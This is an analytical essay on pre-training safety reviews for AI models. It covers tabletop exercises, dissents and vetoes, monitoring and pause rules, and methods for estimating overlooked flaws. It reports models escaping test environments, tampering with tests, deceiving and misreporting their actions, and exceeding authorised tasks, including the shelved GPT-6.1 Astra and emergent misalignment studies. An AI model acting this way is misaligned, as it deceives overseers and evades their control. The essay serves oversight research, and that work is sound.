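The dissenting report is the published practice most like a tabletop exercise on a model plan. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists it under the heading "Dissents (pre-mortems)". Its advantage over an ordinary warning is that the training team has to reply. The reply may be poor, but the reviewers can see both documents before they decide.

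A dissenter working alone avoids the delays and deference of a group discussion but lacks the group's knowledge. They may not know that the company never tested the mirror, and may never meet the engineer who does. Like other assigned critics, they may argue less persuasively than someone who sincerely doubts the plan. They also start from a finished argument, which directs their attention to the risks its writers had already thought of.

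A developer could reduce all of these problems by holding the tabletop exercise first and giving the dissenter the full list of findings, including those the group ranked low. The dissenter would then check the safety case against that list and ask for the closing evidence. This is feasible in the invented case because the exercise takes place almost three weeks before the run. It would be much harder if the training team finished its argument the night before.

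### Three vetoes and an automatic pause

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stops the run is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 66%

With a majority vote it would be only 22%. But vetoes also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound run, the three together will stop 14% of them. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of vetoes, because reviewers who read the same document and work for the same chief executive will often miss the same flaw. Over time a company may also prefer to appoint people who seem unlikely to use a veto. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't confined to one level of management.

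The automatic pause stops the affected run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit. This would help if an alert came at night, when the head of the coding-agent run turns his phone off. It would not have helped OpenAI in June, when on-call staff responded to the alert but advised that the run could continue.

A rule that OpenAI adopted in August fits that case better. Help Net Security reports that when the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June the responders had found real activity, so this rule would have required them to stop it if they had recognised it as a serious violation. A good plan includes both rules so that it covers alerts nobody answers as well as alerts responders are unsure about.

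### When the paperwork is wrong

Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the project still went ahead as if the work were complete.

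Simply counting the open hazards would have given a dissenter a strong objection. This is a good reason to keep the records short and list the open hazards on the first page, since senior reviewers are unlikely to find them on page 180.

Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI's guidelines rely on a list of risks, so a team can cover every item and still miss a risk that nobody listed. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt by a model as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, because the attempt shows what the model is inclined to do. He considers the full list well ahead of current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems fair, though a tabletop exercise has much the same limit, because somebody has to think of the failure.

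### What OpenAI has put into force

When the September guidelines came out, Bu reported that OpenAI was already putting them into practice internally. On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced new processes "such as safety cases". The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

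These reviews are hold points, but the earliest one comes after training, when a model is about to leave research for use by employees. The safety case therefore has to serve as the hold point before an RL run. The role of the senior committees is also rather loosely defined. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, but doesn't specify which ones the group must see.

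| Practice at OpenAI | Status in November 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access for frontier training | In force, according to OpenAI | Only breaches that come to light |
| Monitoring of all frontier RL runs | In force | Accounts of incidents, and reports by outside assessors |
| A central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds | In force | Very little |
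| Safety reviews between stages | In force | Whether OpenAI holds back a release it had planned |
| A written safety case before an RL run | Introduced, though the framework was unfinished in September | Very little without the documents |
| Dissent, reply and individual vetoes | Published as guidelines and being put into practice in September | Very little without the documents |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Same as above | Very little without the records |

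On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This is some evidence that the monitoring worked and that OpenAI was willing to stop, but the isolation still had a hole in it two months after the Hugging Face attack. All of these details come from OpenAI.

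OpenAI has since given outsiders a little more information. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a process in which any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer. Outsiders can compare the dates on a published incident, but they can't see incidents that staff never flagged or that are still under a larger investigation.

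Two American state attorneys general have more power than the public here because they can demand documents that a journalist can't. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that they obtained commitments about this kind of decision, including how to test an unreleased model and when to resume after an incident.

### Commitments that apply before training

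Few current rules apply to a plan for an AI model before training starts, and none of those compared below clearly requires a developer to gather a group to red-team the plan.

| Rule or promise | Force | Does it apply before training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety drills (2023) | Company promise, apparently dropped in 2025 | Yearly, without a link to any particular run |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Company policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Earlier versions promised exercises on pausing training |
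| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | Partly |
| California's frontier AI act | Binding | Mainly covers deployment and extensive internal use |
| NIST's draft guidance on misuse | Voluntary | Partly |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Pledges and contracts | Mostly during and after training |

In its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast future risks, to give safety staff lead time, and to search for "unknown-unknowns". The framework also recommended safety drills at least once a year, so that the company could practise responding to fast-moving emergencies and test whether its response would hold up under commercial pressure. The drills seem to have disappeared from the framework when OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents that rewrite as a sharper focus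 on specific risks with clearer operational guidance. The company told Curi in 2026 that it still holds preparedness exercises, so it may have kept the practice after dropping the written promise. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, which would be a good opportunity to restore the drills.

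Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy similarly committed the company to develop procedures for incidents such as a theft of model weights or a pause in training, and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. These exercises would have rehearsed a response, testing whether Anthropic could stop a training run but not whether the run was a good idea. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Public summaries of the new version describe safety roadmaps and risk reports but don't mention readiness exercises, so it is safer not to count the exercises as a current commitment unless Anthropic confirms it.

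Risk reports let outsiders read an argument and disagree with it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A reader can judge whether those safeguards would be enough, but not whether staff are following them.

The EU's rules apply earlier in a model's development than most. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can know this before training ends and often before it begins. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to identify risk scenarios, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A tabletop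 exercise would be a sensible way to do some of this work, but a company can comply without one. The duties also apply to a model as a whole, so a new RL run on an existing model may not require a new review of the plan.

California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework mainly has to cover decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second draft appeared in January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate misuse before they build a model, partly by looking at what similar models can do. This is similar to a tabletop exercise on a model plan. But the guidance is voluntary, and it is mostly about people who misuse a model, so it doesn't easily cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment to pass a test.

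### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. These evaluators could in principle join an exercise before a training run, read the whole plan and check whether anyone resolved the findings.

The pledge looked uncertain a few weeks later. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the time it published its guidelines on safety cases, and Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues asked the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning outside auditors, and warned that it had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,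 that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals. But if employees are afraid, the dissenting reports will suffer first, because they depend on somebody willing to tell a powerful team that its argument is bad.

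OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine claims about, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo may see training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

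In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The terms leave a gap at the planning stage. OpenAI describes the initial assessments as covering models during training and internal use, so the assessors will mostly be studying decisions the company has already made. Showing them the plan for the next run as well would take OpenAI little extra effort.

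### Correct findings that nobody used

Governments have run much larger exercises than any AI developer is likely to hold, and three are famous because each was followed by a disaster that resembled its scenario. That makes them a biased sample, but they still show where a correct finding can fail to lead to action.

In July 2004, emergency officials from about 50 organisations met for five days in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They expected more than a million people to flee and many others to be trapped in the city. They estimated that the region would need about 1,000 shelters, but they could identify only 784. They also began planning how to rescue and transport the people left behind.

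The exercise produced a draft plan with large gaps by January 2005, but a shortage of money delayed some of the follow-up meetings, and officials were still working on the plan that summer. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people, while thousands of others waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses. The congressional committee that investigated the response concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that the government had not fully implemented the lessons of Pam. Rescuers and medical staff did use parts of the unfinished draft. The group had also correctly identified the transport problem, but nobody was required to prove by a fixed date that buses would be available.

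Exercise Cygnus took place in Britain over three days in October 2016 and involved about 950 people. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concerned hospitals' plans to free beds by moving patients into social care. Participants doubted that care services could cope.

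The government set up a board to act on the results, and its work included drafting emergency legislation that later became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But preparations for a no-deal Brexit took staff away from the rest of the work, and evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that only eight of the 22 recommendations were complete when the pandemic arrived. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes within a month, many of them without a test for the virus. The government also kept the report from the public until October 2020, so few people outside government could have asked whether the recommendations had been carried out.

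After Cygnus, the government had a board, a list and several years to work through it, which is more than most AI developers will have, but there was no consequence for leaving an item open. The government couldn't use a hold point because a minister can't postpone an influenza pandemic, but a developer can use one because it decides when the training run begins.

Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services led in 2019, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, a new influenza virus arrived from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants found that federal agencies didn't agree about who was in charge, that states weren't sure how to request equipment, and that American industry couldn't make enough masks and other supplies. A draft report in October 2019 described these problems.

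The first American case of Covid-19 appeared in January 2020. Hospitals soon ran short of masks, states bid against one another for equipment, and in March the government moved coordination of the response from the health department to FEMA. Three months was too little time to build mask factories, but probably enough to settle which agency would lead. The report listed quick and slow remedies together, and the government had carried out neither kind when the virus arrived.

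The coding-agent developer has the same mix of quick and slow fixes to make in its 20 days. It needs only an afternoon to give an on-call engineer the power to pause training. Checking all 4,000 of the contractor's tasks may take until December. If it does, the developer has to leave out the unchecked tasks, postpone training, or find someone willing to sign off on the risk.

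## What discussion misses, and how to estimate it

Even if the developer of the coding agent settles every finding by 2 November, the trained agent may still fail in ways that nobody at the exercise mentioned. Some failures are very hard to predict from a plan. A developer that holds exercises regularly will also want to estimate roughly how many flaws its groups overlook.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

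In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of deliberately insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to prompts unrelated to the training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A group reviewing the plan for this training would certainly have predicted that the model would write insecure code. To predict the rest, someone would have had to guess that bad examples in one narrow subject would change the model's behaviour in general.

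Wang and colleagues found the same effect with other training data, in models without safety training, and after RL on models that reason before answering. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified a "toxic persona" feature. This feature can be used to predict whether a model will become misaligned in this way, but only once there is a model to examine.

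The strength of the effect varies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested four models fine-tuned on three sets of harmful examples and found misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Versions fine-tuned on harmless examples rarely gave misaligned answers.

Published results like these let a planning group raise failures that once took a trained model to discover. The coding-agent group could ask whether an agent that earns points by tampering with tests would also become dishonest elsewhere, and add a check for this to the plan. But the group still couldn't say whether its own agent would have the problem.

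### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Both reports draw on the same Wall Street Journal article, so they don't confirm each other.

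Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved in one respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

A planning group could have foreseen this trade-off, since an agent that learns not to give up may also learn not to stop and ask. OpenAI's agents had already shown in July how far they would go to pass an evaluation. But the group couldn't have known that this model would fall below OpenAI's standard, and the release decision depended on that.

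Here, unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that went wrong, and they caught it in time. An exercise could have helped mainly by making sure such tests existed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the regression, and an exercise might also have helped there by giving the investigators a starting list of causes suspected before training.

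### Schelling's impossibility theorem

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described the basic limit of such discussions in a 1987 essay on war games, writing that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he can't "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the passage at length. Schelling argued that games can produce insights that analysis and discussion can't, because another player may make a move you would never have considered.

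This is an argument for having somebody play the agent. But the player can only try ideas that occur to them, and a trained agent may do something that would have surprised everyone, including the player.

The theorem also applies to groups, since ten people can't list what would never occur to any of them. An outsider helps by knowing different things, so the contractor's engineer is likely to add more than another training engineer would. Feffer and colleagues saw something similar when they compared attacks on finished models. Crowdworkers with little time concentrated on risks where attacks were easy, which could leave harder areas untested, and inviting more people of the same kind would not have filled those gaps. Subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail.

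Systematic search also helps by prompting ideas people wouldn't otherwise have had. Suppose a group had applied the guide words from a hazard and operability study to the plan for the insecure-code training, where the intended function is that the model learns to write insecure code. "As well as" would have led somebody to ask what else it might learn. That is the right question, but the guide word doesn't supply the answer, and the group could easily have written "other bad coding habits" and moved on. People also miss much of what a method could show them, like the students who overlooked almost two-thirds of the threats in STRIDE's catalogue.

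### How often, and does the safeguard work?

A group can establish that agents might upload files to the package mirror, but it can't establish how often they would. People who test a model can at least put a limit on this. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many species only once should expect the next catch to include new ones. A tester can treat each kind of behaviour as a species. If *n* is the number of tests and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once, the chance that the next test shows something new is about

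f₁ / n

Suppose staff run 2,000 trial tasks in isolation, and ten kinds of behaviour appear only once. The chance that the next task produces a new kind of behaviour is about 0.5%. If no agent has escaped yet, an escape would be new, so 0.5% is also a rough upper limit on the chance of one in the next task. At that rate, there could still be about 20 escapes in 4,000 tasks. The limit applies only if the trial tasks resemble the real ones and the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

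A discussion can't provide such a limit. The participants' worries aren't a random sample of what the agent will do, so if ten people fail to think of an escape, that is only weak evidence that the agent won't find one.

Discussion is also a poor way to find out whether a safeguard works. Researchers studying emergent misalignment have identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a misaligned persona. Someone might propose removing this direction during training, or pushing the model away from it, and the two safeguards sound almost the same when described.

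In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt tried both with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's internal settings. Removing the direction reduced broad misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Pushing the model away from it raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, although a random push of the same size lowered misalignment.

The training method matters too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the model, moved models towards the persona when used on insecure code. Full fine-tuning moved them away from it whatever the data. A planning group would have had little reason to expect this, but it could reasonably have written a finding that nobody had tried the safeguard with this training method. A developer can settle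 that with a small trial run.

### False alarms and unearned reassurance

A participant can voice a worry in ten seconds, but an engineer may need a day to check it. If a group raises 40 worries and only five are real, checking the other 35 at a day each takes an engineer seven working weeks. The developer may then start ignoring findings altogether.

False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards. If the developer gives each environment its own mirror, agents can't exchange files through a shared one, and nobody learns whether they would have. The records don't show whether the change prevented a disaster or wasted money, so participants get little feedback on which of their worries to trust.

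An exercise that finds nothing has the opposite danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plan contains a serious flaw, and an exercise would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the group finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there is still

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

An executive who hears that a group attacked the plan for two days and found nothing serious will probably imagine a much lower figure.

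### Precision and recall

The 40% in this calculation is the exercise's recall, the share of the plan's serious flaws that it finds. Precision, as in the STRIDE study, is the share of findings that are correct. If 18 of a group's 30 findings are real and the plan has 45 real flaws, precision is 60% and recall is 40%. Writing down every suspicion can improve recall but usually lowers precision.

Precision is easier to measure because staff can check many findings individually. An engineer can find out in an hour whether the mirror accepts uploads. Staff can't check findings about the trained agent until it exists, and some will remain undecided even then.

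Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws the group missed. Researchers studying STRIDE could calculate it because experts had worked out which threats applied. In ordinary software, people discover many of the missed defects later. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that inspections catch an average of 57% of defects in code and design documents.

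An exercise on a model plan may well miss a larger share of problems than a code inspection does, because inspectors can often check code against a specification, while a planning group has no correct version of the plan to compare with.

### Planted flaws

One way to estimate recall is to put known flaws into the plan and count how many the group finds. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this idea in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills.

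Suppose the organiser plants five flaws in the plan, and the group finds four of them along with 12 real ones. If the group is equally good at finding planted and real flaws, it has found 80% of the real ones, so the plan has 12 / 0.8 = 15 real flaws in total.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues report the objection of Musa and others that artificial defects are much easier to find than natural ones, because realistic ones are difficult to invent. The group's recall for real flaws may then be well below 80%.

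Real mistakes work better as planted errors than invented ones. For their own study, Briand and colleagues used documents into which experimenters had reinserted defects that people had made or discovered during development. An AI developer could similarly take errors it had to correct in earlier plans and insert them into a copy of the new one. It should avoid well-known mistakes, since participants will recognise them.

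The organiser should warn everyone that the copy contains planted flaws, and reveal them before anyone writes the final findings. Planted flaws also take up time, so they suit the individual reading beforehand better than the four-hour session.

### Comparing findings with later incidents

A developer can also keep the list of findings and compare it with what happens during and after the run. This takes little effort and uses real failures. The main difficulty is that the developer will have fixed the problems it took most seriously, so those failures can't occur. A rare failure may also not happen during one three-week run, even if the group was right to worry about it.

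Hindsight makes the comparison less reliable. After an attack through the mirror, somebody may claim that the finding "mirror could be a security risk" predicted it. The findings therefore need to state in advance what would count as a match, and someone who didn't take part in the exercise should judge whether events match them.

Incidents elsewhere can add evidence. ASPR TRACIE's *Topic Collection Cover Page*, a reading list from a US government service for health emergencies, describes a 2012 review that examined reports on real incidents for common problems that could help planners set exercise objectives. An AI developer could go through METR's 44 documented incidents in the same way and check whether its last exercise covered the conditions that made each one possible. The comparison will still miss incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

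### Two teams and one plan

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many flaws a review missed without planting flaws or waiting a long time. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. In software inspection, two people or teams search the same document separately, and a flaw that both find is like a marked animal caught again.

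Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in the coding-agent plan, team B finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 must be half the total, so the plan has 30. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the teams found and *m* is the number they have in common. Here it is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together, the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered and puts their combined recall at 83%.

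The calculation works only if both teams independently examine the same version of the plan and every flaw is equally easy to find. Somebody first has to remove false alarms and decide which findings describe the same flaw, which isn't always obvious. For example, "Nobody can stop the run at night" and "the head of the run has no deputy" might be one flaw or two.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the plan also contains 20 flaws that neither team can see because nobody on either team understands the contractor's software. The real total is then 50, but the two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30. The teams believe they have found 83% of the flaws when they have found only half. The same problem occurs in a milder form whenever some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as if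 few flaws remain.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams specialise. If team A consists of security engineers and team B of training engineers, they may find only four of the same flaws. The formula then gives 75, even if the plan has far fewer flaws. An organiser who wants a usable estimate should give both teams a similar mix of people, but this makes shared blind spots more likely. No arrangement of two teams avoids both problems completely.

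### How accurate is the estimate?

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on documents whose defects were known. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had each read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects. The researchers grouped the readers' results in twos, threes and larger sets, and compared each group's estimate with the true number. Requirements documents describe in ordinary language what a system should do, so they're closer than code is to a plan for an AI model.

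The Lincoln–Petersen estimate was typically 45% too low with two readers, and an extended version was 34% too low with three. None of the six estimators the researchers tried was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. For four or more, they recommended the "jackknife", which allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

If the estimate of 30 flaws in the coding-agent plan were also 45% too low, the real number would be about 55, and the two teams would have found fewer than half. Correcting every estimate this way didn't work when Briand and colleagues tried it, because the error differed too much between documents and the correction roughly tripled the variance of the two-reader estimates.

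Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found the same bias in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attributed the underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't completely meet. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most studies recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed practical experience with these methods.

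A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and their company repeats any inspection that finds less than 57% of the defects. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so the inspectors appear to have found 83%. The company accepts the inspection, which is correct because the true figure of 67% is also above the threshold.

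They then simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations. Chapman's variant of the two-reader formula, devised for small numbers, led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection. But each reader had some chance of finding every simulated defect, so the simulation leaves out the complete blind spots that matter most here.

An exercise with ten participants already produces better data than two teams do, because everyone writes a private list before the discussion. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, gives an estimator that can use such lists:

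N = S + Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

*S* is the number of different flaws on all the lists, *Q*₁ the number that exactly one person named, and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two people named. If the lists contain 24 different flaws, of which one person named 12 and two people named six, the estimate is 24 + 144 / 12 = 36. Ecologists treat this as a lower limit on the total. But when participants have jobs as different as lawyer and training engineer, many flaws will appear on only one list because of that difference, which can push the estimate too high.

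The facilitator can also ask participants how much they think they have missed, which takes a minute. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors' own estimates had a median error of zero, though the students who used STRIDE seemed unable to tell how much they had missed. A large gap between the participants' guesses and the calculated figure is worth discussing.

The developer should treat any estimate as a reason to keep looking. Another session is probably worthwhile if an estimated 12 flaws remain, and even an estimate of zero may mean that everyone in the group missed the same flaws.

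### What studies of emergency exercises measured

Emergency planners have held exercises for decades, so their research may show how well exercises work. *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Participants knew more about procedures afterwards and felt more competent and confident. The most often reported benefits for organisations were finding gaps in plans and having opportunities to share lessons.

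This result is encouraging because an exercise on a model plan is also meant to find gaps. But a count of gaps found doesn't show how many the participants overlooked. Only a few of the 86 studies reported any long-term effect on how people did their jobs or responded to a real emergency. Skryabina and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response.

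More recently, *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) reviewed cheaper, less realistic simulations of emergencies such as mass-casualty incidents. It found that these can provide many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, including practice in teamwork and finding gaps in plans. This suggests that an exercise can be useful without being realistic, but the benefits are again to the participants and their plans, and don't show that the exercises reduce deaths in a later emergency.

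Later performance is hard to measure because real emergencies are rare and differ from one another. AI developers, by contrast, train models often and test each one within weeks or months, so they could find out fairly soon whether a planning group was right.

### A trial on real models

A developer could compare the findings of an exercise with the results of tests on the model that the plan produces. It would be irresponsible to leave a dangerous flaw in a plan just to see what happens, so the trial should use small models with harmless tasks in isolated environments. The procedure might be:

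1. The developer fixes the plan for a small model and gives it to two groups of similar people.
2. One group holds a tabletop exercise. Members of the other spend the same number of hours reading the plan alone, and the organiser pools their lists.
3. Both groups state, for each finding, how likely the failure is and what test result would confirm it. An outside assessor keeps the lists sealed.
4. The developer trains the model without changing the plan, unless the assessor sees a danger that the isolation wouldn't contain.
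5. Testers who haven't seen the lists run their usual tests. The assessor then gives them the lists, and they test each finding that the usual tests didn't cover.
6. Judges who don't know which group wrote a finding decide which findings match which failures.

The comparison with people reading alone is important because it shows the developer what the meeting adds. For the last step, matching failures, human judges are probably better than a language model. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that a model in one of Anthropic's benchmarks agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of judgements about research proposals, although matching failures may be easier.

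The invented results below are for one exercise and one model.

| | Tests showed the failure | Tests didn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| The group named it | 6 | 9 |
| The group didn't name it | 8 | Unknown |

The group named six of the 14 failures found in testing, so its recall against the tests was 43%. It made 15 findings in total, so its precision was at least 40%. The other nine may be false alarms or real failures that the tests missed.

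The second possibility is serious. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in the same month that single-prompt tests can miss failures that develop over a conversation, and that automated judges can overlook harmful content. The developer should therefore continue the comparison while staff use the model, and reclassify a finding if the failure appears later.

Tests on a model also can't confirm findings about people. A claim that nobody can stop the run at night needs its own test, such as an unannounced call to the on-call engineer at 2 a.m. Without such drills, the trial would count some of the exercise's most useful findings as false alarms.

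One model isn't enough to estimate recall precisely. With 14 failures, a recall of 43% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. Twelve models with 14 failures each would reduce the margin to between seven and eight points if the failures were independent. Failures in one model often share a cause, so the true margin would be wider.

If each exercise takes six people two days, at the earlier invented rate of $2,500 per person per day, the two groups together cost $60,000 per model, or $720,000 for 12 models. That excludes training and testing the models, which the developer may be doing anyway.

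Small models may not fail in the same ways as the developer's most capable one, so a good result on them wouldn't prove that exercises work for a frontier run. A developer could get some evidence on larger models by giving groups the old plan for a model it has already tested, if the participants don't know the results. This would cost much less and could start immediately, but people who could understand the plan may well have heard how the model turned out.
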